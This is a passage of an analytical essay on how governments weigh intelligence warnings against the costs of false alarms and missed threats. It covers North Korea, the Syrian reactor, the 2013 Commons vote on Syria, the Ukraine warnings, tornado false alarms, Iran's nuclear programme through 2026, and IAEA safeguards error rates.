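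The deal might have collapsed anyway, because North Korea was already breaking its promises and the United States could hardly have ignored this forever. But Washington could have kept sending oil while it bargained over the uranium, which some officials did not want to do. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, wrote in his memoir that the intelligence gave him the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the agreement.

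The invasion of Iraq cannot explain the US response in 2002, because it had not yet happened, but it did affect the reaction in 2007. Lewis jokingly predicted editorials accusing the administration of "fixing the facts around the policy", a phrase from a leaked British memo about Iraq. But he also noted that journalists had been reporting specific doubts about the North Korean estimate since 2003. DeTrani's lower confidence might reflect new caution after Iraq or simply the agencies' failure to find a plant after more than four years of looking, and the available evidence fits either explanation.

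### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The following April, American intelligence officials told reporters in a *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) that the building had been a nearly finished reactor of a North Korean type, suited to making plutonium.

The agencies had suspected nuclear cooperation between North Korea and Syria for years. They had also found the building in satellite photographs, but could see no cooling system or power supply that would identify it as a reactor. In spring 2007 they obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some showing the inside of the building during construction. They matched its windows, doors and holes with those in the satellite photographs. Makovsky (2012) reports in *The Silent Strike* that in March 2007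 Israeli agents secretly took information from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission.

Officials also asked separate teams to look for other explanations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, the best alternative the teams found was that Syria had built a fake reactor. One official at the April briefing said that "lessons learned" from previous experience had made the process more rigorous. He was probably referring to Iraq, though he did not name it.

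The agencies told President Bush they had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had been cooperating on nuclear matters for a decade, medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build the reactor, and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. They had found no plant for making the reactor's fuel or for extracting plutonium.

The officials still believed that the reactor was for weapons, because they could see no other logical use for it. One told reporters that the low rating was "not more or less sure" and described only how much evidence they had. This is close to the combination of near-certainty and low confidence that the National Intelligence University researchers had dismissed as nonsense. A president who heard "low confidence" could easily have thought the agencies doubted that Syria wanted a bomb.

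Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted the United States to destroy the reactor. According to Ynetnews, Bush writes in his memoir that he rejected a bombing raid because attacking a country without warning or an announced justification would create "severe blowback". He also thought a covert raid was too risky. He told Olmert that he could not justify an attack "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". Bush preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force, but Israel decided not to wait.

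The main evidence that Iraq affected the decision comes from the journalist Bob Woodward, whose *The lesson Cheney didn't learn* (2011) says that the CIA's specialists were pleased to have avoided overreaching as in the Iraq case. A longer extract in *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), on Lewis's blog Arms Control Wonk, adds that Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, later told others he had shaped his presentation to discourage a strike because he thought the intelligence was weak. If so, Hayden was both reporting a probability and influencing the president's judgment about how much harm each kind of error would do.

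Woodward relied partly on anonymous sources, and three officials who took part in the discussions call his version "revisionist and misleading" in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, 2011). Lewis also doubts that the intelligence can explain the decision. He doesn't understand why anyone found the missing plants reassuring, since the agencies might not have known where they were. A strike would also have been safer before the reactor started up, and the agencies thought it could start at any time.

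The war in Iraq gave Bush other reasons for caution. About 150,000 American troops were fighting next door to Syria, and a second conflict would have endangered them even if everyone had trusted the CIA. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian reactor* instead attributes his caution to the damage that exaggerated claims about Iraq had done to the relationship between intelligence and policy. Bush's remark to Olmert fits this account, because he seems to have wanted a judgement he could defend in public as well as one he believed.

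A government that expects other countries to disbelieve its evidence can have a higher threshold for striking, even when its leader trusts the warning. Suppose a mistaken strike does one unit of harm and leaving a real threat alone does nine. The threshold is then a 10% probability that the threat is real. If other countries would refuse to believe the evidence, even a strike on a real reactor might do three units of harm through lost support. Striking a real threat then prevents a net six units of harm instead of nine, and the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 6), or about 14%.

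The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Nobody has publicly proved that Syria had the rest of a weapons programme. American caution did no visible harm, since Israel destroyed the reactor before it had any fuel. It might have done great harm if Israel had been cautious too, because the Islamic State group later controlled that part of Syria.

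### The House of Commons vote of August 2013

On 21 August 2013, a chemical attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. Eight days later, Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support a military response in principle. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged with high confidence that it was "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible, but it was less sure of the government's motive.

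According to Hansard's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), the official record of the debate, Cameron told MPs that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons at least 14 times before and had been attacking the area where the latest attack took place. He also said the Joint Intelligence Committee did not think the opposition could have carried out an attack on this scale. He admitted that he could not be completely certain, and Channel 4 News (2013) quotes him as saying there was "no one smoking piece of evidence".

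Cameron raised Iraq himself, recalling how he had sat in the Commons in 2003 wanting to believe everything Tony Blair told him. He said Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and he had told President Obama that Britain would have to move in steps because of this damage. His motion therefore required MPs to wait for the United Nations inspectors' findings and hold a second vote before British forces took part. This is unusually direct evidence that Iraq affected a later decision, because the prime minister said so at the time and changed his plans accordingly.

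MPs rejected even this cautious motion, by 285 votes to 272. They also rejected a Labour amendment by 332 to 220, as UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013) records. Full Fact's *Syria* summarises the amendment's stricter conditions for military action as findings by the inspectors, a vote in the Security Council, a clear legal basis and another vote by MPs. Cameron then ruled out British participation.

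If seven MPs had switched sides, the government would have won by one vote. Distrust left over from Iraq could easily have swayed that many, but so could other concerns. MPs asked whether an attack would be legal, why Syria's neighbours could not act instead, and how a limited strike would deter people who had already accepted 100,000 deaths. An MP who fully believed the intelligence could still ask these questions. Cameron also linked public scepticism to war-weariness and economic hardship, according to Parallel Parliament's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons Debate* (2013).

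Some of the questions did concern the evidence. One MP said people were worried that the attack seemed to have no logic. Julian Lewis (2013), in *Syria Chemical Weapons Debate*, noted that the intelligence committee had described its evidence as "limited but growing". He asked Cameron to show it to the MPs already cleared to read secret material, which would have let other people check it without making it public.

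In September the inspectors confirmed that rockets had delivered the nerve agent sarin, though they had no mandate to say who had fired them. The vote had mixed consequences. Two days after the vote, Obama decided to ask Congress before striking, and Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan under which Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Limited air strikes would probably not have removed that much. But Cameron had warned that the Syrian government would use such weapons again if nobody punished it, and in 2017 it killed more than 80 people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

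### The warnings about Ukraine

From late 2021 the United States and Britain warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. They were predicting an attack rather than trying to prove that a hidden weapon existed, so the case is useful here only for how far other governments trusted them. In December an American official said Russia was planning an offensive "as soon as early 2022", according to NDU Press (2023). For weeks American officials also said President Putin had not made a final decision. On 18 February President Biden said he was "convinced" that Putin had decided, and six days later Russia invaded.

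Several allies had remained unconvinced until then. Chatham House's *The interconnected impacts of the Iraq war* (2023) says that their own agencies thought Russia would stop short of an invasion, and that they were unwilling to accept American and British statements without being able to assess the information themselves. In the Associated Press's *Intelligence sharing by the US and its allies has saved lives* (2025), former NATO spokesperson Oana Lungescu also links the scepticism to Iraq. A narrative reposted on Seenthis says French and German officials remembered the emphatic American claims of 2003.

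The allies mostly agreed with the United States about what Russia was doing. Satellite photographs showed the troops, and French military intelligence had followed the build-up closely. They disagreed about what Putin wanted. France's top general later said his analysts had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and had thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but they assumed Putin would weigh it as they did.

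Estonia's foreign intelligence service, however, warned that Russia would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February. Estonia had also heard the American claims about Iraq, so a government could remember them and still take the threat to Ukraine seriously. But Estonia borders Russia, and it had backed the United States in 2003, when France and Germany opposed the war. The comparison cannot show whether memories of Iraq, geography or better analysis explains why Estonia's assessment differed from theirs.

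Ukraine's leaders had their own reasons to doubt the warnings. President Zelensky thought Putin was probably bluffing and feared that talk of war would cause panic and damage the economy. According to the account on Seenthis, an American official told Ukraine's foreign minister in November 2021 to start digging trenches, but had no details to give when the Ukrainians asked for them.

American officials dealt with the distrust partly by releasing secrets. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes how Biden's government shared intelligence with allies and published some of it. The government wanted to persuade people who doubted American intelligence after Iraq, but also to unite NATO and counter Russian disinformation. Each release could show Russia which people or organisations the United States was watching and help it protect itself. A government with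 more credibility might have needed to reveal less.

Some of the more specific warnings were wrong. Officials had suggested 20 January and 16 February as likely dates for the invasion, and when those dates passed without one, critics compared the officials to the boy who cried wolf. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* lists crying wolf among the risks of frequent public warnings. The American agencies also wrongly expected Russia to win quickly. But the invasion proved their main warning right, and according to Chatham House, trust in American and British intelligence began to recover in February 2022.

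### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

Tornado warnings allow a much better test of the cry-wolf effect because there are thousands of them, and forecasters soon learn which were false. Around 2010, roughly three in four American tornado warnings were false alarms. The share of warnings that no tornado follows is called the false-alarm ratio, which is different from the false-alarm rate in the earlier country example.

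In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used regression, a statistical method for separating one influence from others, to compare tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more, depending on how they measured the ratio. Deaths and injuries are better evidence than what people say they would do. But false alarms were not assigned at random, so areas with many of them may also have differed in ways the regression missed.

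Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found no such effect. They surveyed 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States and compared their answers with each county's record of tornado warnings. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People did not know how accurate their local warnings were, and generally overestimated their accuracy. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who worry about tornadoes pay more attention to warnings. The survey relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, which might explain why it disagrees with the casualty figures.

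In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze brought a much larger penalty. A computer advised the volunteers, with a different proportion of false alarms for different groups. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice.

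False alarms can therefore make people respond less to warnings, but the effect is not reliable and may be small unless false alarms are very common. Reducing false alarms can also increase missed threats. After the deadly tornadoes of 2011, some meteorologists blamed false alarms for deaths. By 2017, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters were missing more tornadoes and giving people less time to shelter. Simmons and Sutter had found that false alarms and shorter notice affected casualties by about the same amount, which suggests that changing the warning threshold alone would save few lives.

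We can learn little about governments from these effect sizes. A resident may hear dozens of tornado warnings, but a government seldom has to decide whether a warning justifies war. Taking shelter takes a few minutes, while a mistaken air strike may kill people, so a slight loss of trust could matter more to a minister than to a householder. After Iraq, many people also suspected that officials had lied, which people rarely suspect of weather forecasters. But governments have their own analysts and satellites and can check a warning before they act, as the allies tried to do over Ukraine.

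Someone who wants to include the cry-wolf effect in a decision threshold must also estimate how soon another real threat will come. Suppose a false alarm does one unit of harm in itself, a miss does nine, and each false alarm makes a government 10 percentage points less likely to respond to the next real threat. If such a threat is certain to arrive before trust recovers, a false alarm does 1.9 units of harm in total, and the threshold rises from 10% to about 17%. If the chance is only 10%, the threshold rises to just under 11%.

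The benefit of stating probabilities may carry over to AI better than the casualty figures, because it concerns how people use advice when a mistake would have serious consequences. In 2007 Hayden gave Bush a judgement that the agencies believed but had labelled low confidence. If he had added a percentage, Bush would have known how likely they thought it was that Syria was building a bomb.

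## Iran: disputed estimates from 2007 to 2026

In 2007, while American officials were deciding what to do about Syria's reactor, US intelligence agencies were rewriting their estimate of Iran's nuclear programme. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group had revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, then found that Iran had been concealing nuclear activities for years. Iran said it only wanted nuclear power.

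Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations mostly use low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium, but the same centrifuges can make both. An enrichment plant is therefore much better evidence of a country's capability than of its intentions.

### The November 2007 estimate

In 2005 the agencies had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. *The 2007 NIE on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013), a study for the CIA, describes how they changed this judgement. A draft of the new National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), finished in June 2007, reached essentially the same conclusions as in 2005. Then new information arrived, and analysts spent months evaluating it, partly because they feared that Iran had planted it. The final NIE, which had 140 pages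 and 1,500 source notes, opened with the high-confidence judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003.

In a footnote, the agencies defined the programme as work on designing and building a weapon, and any secret conversion or enrichment of uranium. This excluded Iran's declared enrichment, which had resumed in January 2006 and was expanding at Natanz. In the agencies' view, Iran had therefore stopped working on the bomb itself, but it was openly learning to make the material for one.

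The agencies had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the weapons programme by mid-2007, and they did not know whether it intended to build a bomb. They had moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping the option open. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, which oversees the writing of NIEs, had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire weapons programme.

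The forecast for enrichment hardly changed. The agencies thought Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. They considered late 2009 possible but very unlikely, and the State Department's intelligence bureau did not expect it before 2013.

The agencies had meant to keep the estimate secret, but President Bush released the main judgements on 3 December because he expected them to leak. Public debate focused on the opening clause. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the NIE a "great victory", and Bush found other governments less willing to impose new sanctions. Yet the sanctions were a response to Iran's enrichment, which the agencies had said was continuing. Treverton thinks the document should have opened with a warning that it was not about the declared programme. It also left out the fact that making the material,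 not designing the weapon, would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb.

### Whether the agencies were overcorrecting for Iraq

Bush later wondered whether the agencies had tried so hard to avoid repeating their mistake on Iraq that they had underestimated Iran. If so, this was the second half of the beta-shift cycle, in which a false alarm makes an agency reluctant to raise another alarm. John Bolton, by then out of government, suggested another motive, saying that if the agencies had written the estimate's first sentence to discourage a tougher policy, they had gone beyond their job.

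Those responsible for the NIE answered that they had followed the evidence. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw it, said that reforms after Iraq had improved the analysis by requiring a formal review of every source. Hayden, the CIA's director, recalled spending several afternoons telling the lead analysts to prove their conclusion, and said they had done so.

The timing supports Fingar and Hayden. When the analysts wrote the June draft, the reforms were already taking hold and everyone involved remembered Iraq, but the draft still repeated the judgement of 2005. If the analysts had merely become afraid of another false alarm, they would probably have softened that judgement by then. They changed it only after receiving new information. Memories of Iraq might have made them more willing to believe the new information, though their efforts to rule out Iranian deception count against this.

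Critics had stronger arguments about what the halt meant. The agencies credited the halt to international scrutiny and pressure, and inferred that diplomacy might keep the programme frozen. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, pointed out that American forces had overthrown the governments of two of Iran's neighbours shortly before the halt, so Iran's leaders may have stopped because they feared an invasion. If so, they might start again once the fear passed. Other critics noted that the agencies had needed about four years to discover the halt, and asked how long they would need to discover a restart. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, argued that publishing the judgements had set back efforts to contain Iran, which could be true even if every judgement was correct.

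### What inspectors and a stolen archive added

The IAEA published its final assessment of Iran's past weapons work in December 2015. It concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It also assessed that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The agency had no credible sign of such work after 2009.

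In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages and computer files about the old programme. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented some of them that April. The files described a plan, called Amad, to build five warheads of about ten kilotons each, and showed that Iran had got further by 2003 than outsiders had known. Documents from that year also discussed dividing the work into open and secret parts so that some of it could continue.

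Netanyahu's supporters and the defenders of the 2007 estimate can both cite these papers. They confirm that Iran had a weapons programme, lied about it, and closed the main effort in 2003. They also suggest that "halted" was too simple a word, and that the Department of Energy was right to doubt that everything had stopped. But most of the documents date from 2003 or earlier, so they are poor evidence of what Iran wanted 15 years later. Israel also chose which ones outsiders could see, and Iran called them forgeries.

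Inspectors later found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. This made Iran's past concealment look worse, but it did not show that the programme had resumed.

The 2007 NIE did less well on secret enrichment. The agencies judged that Iran had probably not resumed it by the middle of that year. In 2009 Western governments revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran said construction began in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA had evidence that it began earlier. If that evidence was right, the agencies missed a secret facility while correctly reporting the halt in weapons work.

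### Material, weapon and decision

People who ask how close Iran is to a bomb may want to know how soon it could produce enough material, how soon it could build a weapon, or whether its leaders have decided to build one. An accurate answer to one question can badly mislead someone who is asking another.

The time Iran would need to make the material for a bomb depends mostly on how far it has already enriched its uranium. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. To reach 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six major powers, centrifuges must remove roughly 800 of the other atoms. Reaching 60% requires removing about 180 more, but going from 60% to the 90% typical of bombs requires removing only about another four. (These figures ignore the uranium-235 lost along the way.) The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began enriching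 to 60% in 2021. In June 2025 the American commander in the Middle East, General Michael Kurilla, told Congress that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb in about a week.

Building the weapon takes longer, because engineers must turn the uranium into metal, shape it, and surround it with explosives that detonate at the right moment. Before the June 2025 strikes, American agencies thought Iran could probably produce the material and build a bomb in about three to six months, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. In the same month, CNN reported that the agencies thought Iran was up to three years from a weapon it could deliver to a target. Both estimates could be right, since a crude device is much easier to make than a warhead that fits on a missile.

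These are all estimates of how long the work would take if Iran's leaders ordered it, not forecasts of when Iran will have a bomb. A country can stay three months away from a bomb for many years. The hardest question is whether the leaders have given the order, because a few people can decide this without leaving any trace that a satellite or inspector could detect.

| Question | American view in 2007 | Early to mid-2025 | 2026 |
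|---|---|---|---|
| Enough material for one bomb | Probably between 2010 and 2015 | About a week after a decision | Unclear, with the known plants wrecked but the uranium unaccounted for |
| A finished weapon | No separate date in the public judgements | Three to six months after a decision | Nine months to a year after a decision |
| A decision to build one | Weapons work halted in 2003; current intention unknown | Iran was not building a weapon | March: no effort to rebuild enrichment; July: a new leader reportedly wants a weapon |

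### The strikes of June 2025

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate in March 2025 that the intelligence agencies believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. According to Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025), she added that a long taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public was eroding and that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without the bomb. In their written assessment, quoted in Iran Times (2025), the agencies wrote that pressure on Khamenei to restart the programme had probably grown.

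Israel disagreed. When it attacked on 13 June, Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within a year, or within a few months. The Wall Street Journal reported that American officials who had seen the Israeli intelligence did not think it showed that Iran had decided to build one. Scientists might study detonators because their leaders had ordered a bomb, or because those leaders wanted the option of building one quickly later. Israel has not published enough of its evidence for outsiders to tell which explanation fits better.

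President Trump sided with Israel and said Gabbard was "wrong". ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump* records that members of Congress raised the remark with her again in 2026. FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025) reports that Gabbard thought she and Trump were saying "the same thing". She then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish assembling one. Many people heard this as a retreat, but it did not contradict her March testimony, which was about what Iran had decided to do rather than what it was capable of doing.

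On 22 June American aircraft bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, appeared to contradict him, according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026). Press reports said that the assessment, made with low confidence, found that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Gabbard replied that the facilities "have been destroyed", according to Kirkwood's *Flashback* (2026). In July a Pentagon spokesman estimated the delay at one to two years.

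Part of this dispute was over whether to measure the time Iran would need to rebuild its enrichment plants or the time it would need to build a bomb. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three plants known to be working, and rebuilding them could take years. But about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% may have survived, much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran would need only a small secret plant to finish enriching it, so it could build a bomb well before it had replaced the plants it lost. The agencies later settled on an estimate of nine months to a year for building a bomb, about six months longer than before the strikes.

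### The war of 2026

In early 2026 Trump was considering another attack. According to TRT World's *Trump weighs Iran strike despite intel saying no imminent nuclear threat*, American and Israeli agencies had found little evidence that Iran had resumed high-level enrichment or taken concrete steps towards a warhead, and they thought much of the uranium was buried and out of reach. The United States and Israel attacked anyway on 28 February, during negotiations over the programme, and killed Khamenei on the first day.

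Trump told congressional leaders on 4 March that without the attack Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Time (2026) notes that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had said the day before that his agency had "no evidence of Iran building a nuclear bomb". Trump's own intelligence agencies had estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year.

Gabbard's written testimony to the Senate that month included the judgement that Iran had made no effort since June 2025 to rebuild its capacity to enrich uranium. She left this out when she spoke and said that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage. Senator Mark Warner accused her of omitting "the parts that contradict the president", and she replied that she had run short of time (Newsmax's *Tulsi Gabbard Pressed on Iran at Threats Hearing* (2026)). When senators pressed her, she stood by the written judgement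 but added that Iran still intended to rebuild.

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told the same hearing that Iran posed an "immediate threat". According to Jewish Insider's *Iranian regime is ‘intact but largely degraded’ amid strikes* (2026), he also said that Iran had been unable to enrich uranium to 60% since the 2025 strikes. The two statements are compatible, because his case for the war rested partly on Iran's missiles. But the second makes it very hard to believe that Iran could have had a bomb within two weeks. Joe Kent, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, had resigned the day before, saying that Iran posed no imminent threat.

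By May the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed, because the American attacks had concentrated on Iran's leaders and conventional forces. In June the two governments signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, but fighting resumed in July. American agencies meanwhile believed that Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, wanted a warhead small enough for a long-range missile. But Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reports that much of the evidence about his views was from before the war, and that he had not appeared or spoken in public since an air strike wounded him on the war's first day. The same article relays a report that Iran had moved centrifuges to a fortified site called Pickaxe Mountain, possibly just to protect them.

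The IAEA could not settle these questions. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency's inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025. Since then Iran had kept them out of every bombed site. In September 2026 they visited the Bushehr power station. That month the agency's board also referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council for failing to meet its obligations. On 13 November the IAEA reported that it could not locate 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, or 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. It therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of this material.

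The agency also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing began before they could visit (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*).

In October Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild Iran's damaged nuclear facilities. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)). Three days later Grossi said he could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful. At the end of November nobody outside Iran could rule out that it was building a bomb, though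 no one had publicly shown that it was.

### What each side feared

Those who favoured attacking thought that an Iranian bomb could kill millions of people and that nothing could be done if it were discovered too late, because few governments would dare to attack a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, told a congressional committee that "you'd have to assume the higher end" of the range of possible deaths. This was a worst-case estimate of the harm, which is separate from the probability that Iran would build or use a bomb. Trump said he had expected the stock market to fall by 25% and had thought that loss worth accepting, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026). As with Iraq, we can infer little about his error-cost ratio from his willingness to accept the loss, because he also claimed that the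 threat was almost certain.

Opponents pointed to the harm a war would do whether or not Iran wanted a bomb. The 2026 war killed thousands of people and disrupted oil supplies more than any previous event, and by November the Pentagon put the war's military cost to the United States at $48.3 billion. Before it began, intelligence and other senior officials warned Trump about casualties, regional attacks and nuclear risks. Gabbard warned that killing Khamenei could bring a more radical government to power, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz*.

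The loss of inspections also did harm, although the harm is difficult to measure. Other countries rely on warning time, which is the time Iran needs to build a bomb minus the time others need to notice that it has started. The 2025 strikes added about six months to the time Iran needs, so they shortened the warning if losing the inspectors delayed detection by more than six months. Inspectors who came almost daily might have noticed missing uranium within days or weeks. Satellites and spies are still watching Iran, and Israel reportedly tracked the centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, so the added delay may be much less than six months. But the agencies took four years to learn of the halt in 2003.

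Iran's leaders may also have a stronger motive to build a bomb after two attacks they could not deter. Supporters and opponents of the war can both cite the evidence about Mojtaba Khamenei. Supporters can say that he already wanted a bomb, so the threat was real. Opponents can reply that his wishes mattered much less until the war killed his father and put him in charge.

### How the weights change the decision

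Two governments can agree on the evidence and still act differently. Suppose both think there is a 10% chance that Iran will build a bomb if nobody attacks. One believes that a missed bomb would be 19 times as bad as an unnecessary war, which gives it a threshold of 5% for attacking, so it attacks. The other believes that a missed bomb would be four times as bad, which gives it a threshold of 20%, so it keeps negotiating. Arguing about centrifuges won't settle their disagreement, because it is about how bad each mistake would be.

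An attack may reduce the chance of a bomb without eliminating it, though, and the war does harm even if the threat is real. If attacking cuts the chance of a bomb from 10% to 4%, it is worthwhile only if a bomb would be more than about 17 times as bad as the war. If it cuts the chance only to 8%, a bomb would have to be more than 50 times as bad.

But an attack might raise the chance of an Iranian bomb from 10% to 12%, by giving Iran a stronger motive and removing the inspectors. Attacking would then be unjustified at any ratio, and the more someone feared an Iranian bomb, the stronger the case against attacking would be. At a ratio of 100, the extra two percentage points would add two units of expected harm to the one unit from the war. People who dread a missed threat equally can therefore disagree about bombing Iran because they disagree about whether it would make an Iranian bomb more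 or less likely.

Later events may not settle this. If Iran never builds a bomb, supporters of the attacks can say they worked, and opponents can say Iran had never decided to build one. If Iran does build one, supporters can say the attacks did not go far enough, and opponents can say the attacks gave Iran the reason to build it.

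## Nuclear inspections: error rates fixed in advance

IAEA inspectors regularly enter civilian nuclear plants to count and measure the nuclear material there, though Iran has kept them away from its bombed sites. For these inspections, the IAEA decides in advance what rate of false alarms it will accept and what chance it wants of detecting a diversion, meaning the removal of nuclear material for weapons or for an unknown purpose. The intelligence agencies that assessed Iraq and Iran stated no such figures.

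### Balancing the books

The main method is material accountancy, which works like a financial audit. A plant's operator records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves and, usually once a year, measures everything on the site. Inspectors check some of the measurements themselves. The gap between the books and the stocktaking is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

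For example, a plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg should have 150 kg left. If the operator finds only 145 kg, the MUF is 5 kg.

Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero for sealed fuel rods, which inspectors can count. It is rarely zero for powders and liquids, because measurements have error and material sticks in pipes and corners. A government that wanted plutonium for a bomb could remove some, report the shortfall honestly and hope that inspectors would blame the measurements.

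The agency judges shortfalls against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amounts are 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which allow for what a bomb-maker would lose in processing. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* says it is incorrect to describe a significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb, as people often do. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces a Natural Resources Defense Council estimate that a 20-kiloton bomb needs about 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium if its makers have little skill and 3 kg if they have a lot.

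### The stated rates

The IAEA's current safeguards glossary (2022) defines the detection probability as the chance of identifying an event such as the diversion of one significant quantity. The false-alarm probability is the chance that the statistics show material missing when nobody has diverted any. The glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm probability, and lists 20%, 50% and 90% as the common low, medium and high targets for detection probability.

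The IAEA's 2001 glossary set the false-alarm probability at "0.05 or less" and gave detection levels of 20% and 90%. The agency may have become less tolerant of false alarms since then, but its practice may not have changed, because the old wording already allowed 1%. Both editions explain that a low false-alarm probability limits the number of false leads inspectors must investigate.

The detection levels determine how many items inspectors check. The agency's formula is n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where n is the number to check, N is the number in the store, β is the accepted chance of a miss, and D is the number a thief would have to empty. Suppose a store has 100 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, so a thief would have to empty four to steal 8 kg. To have a 90% chance of checking at least one of those four, inspectors must measure 44 containers. They must measure 16 for a 50% chance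 and 6 for a 20% chance.

Inspectors can therefore raise the detection probability at this store by checking more containers. But the formula assumes that they will recognise an empty container when they measure it. If the thief took 80 grams from every container instead, each would be only 4% short, and checking more of them would not help much unless the instruments were precise enough to detect that shortfall.

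### What a large plant could hide

Precision matters even more at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. Let s be the standard deviation of the measurement error in the plant's MUF. If nothing is missing, the results form a bell curve around zero and 5% of them exceed 1.65s, so an alarm threshold of 1.65s gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

If someone has diverted material, the curve moves up by the amount taken. For 95% of the results to exceed the alarm level, the middle of the curve must be another 1.65s above that level. A diversion must therefore be about 3.3s for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it. This distance between the two curves is called d′ in signal detection theory.

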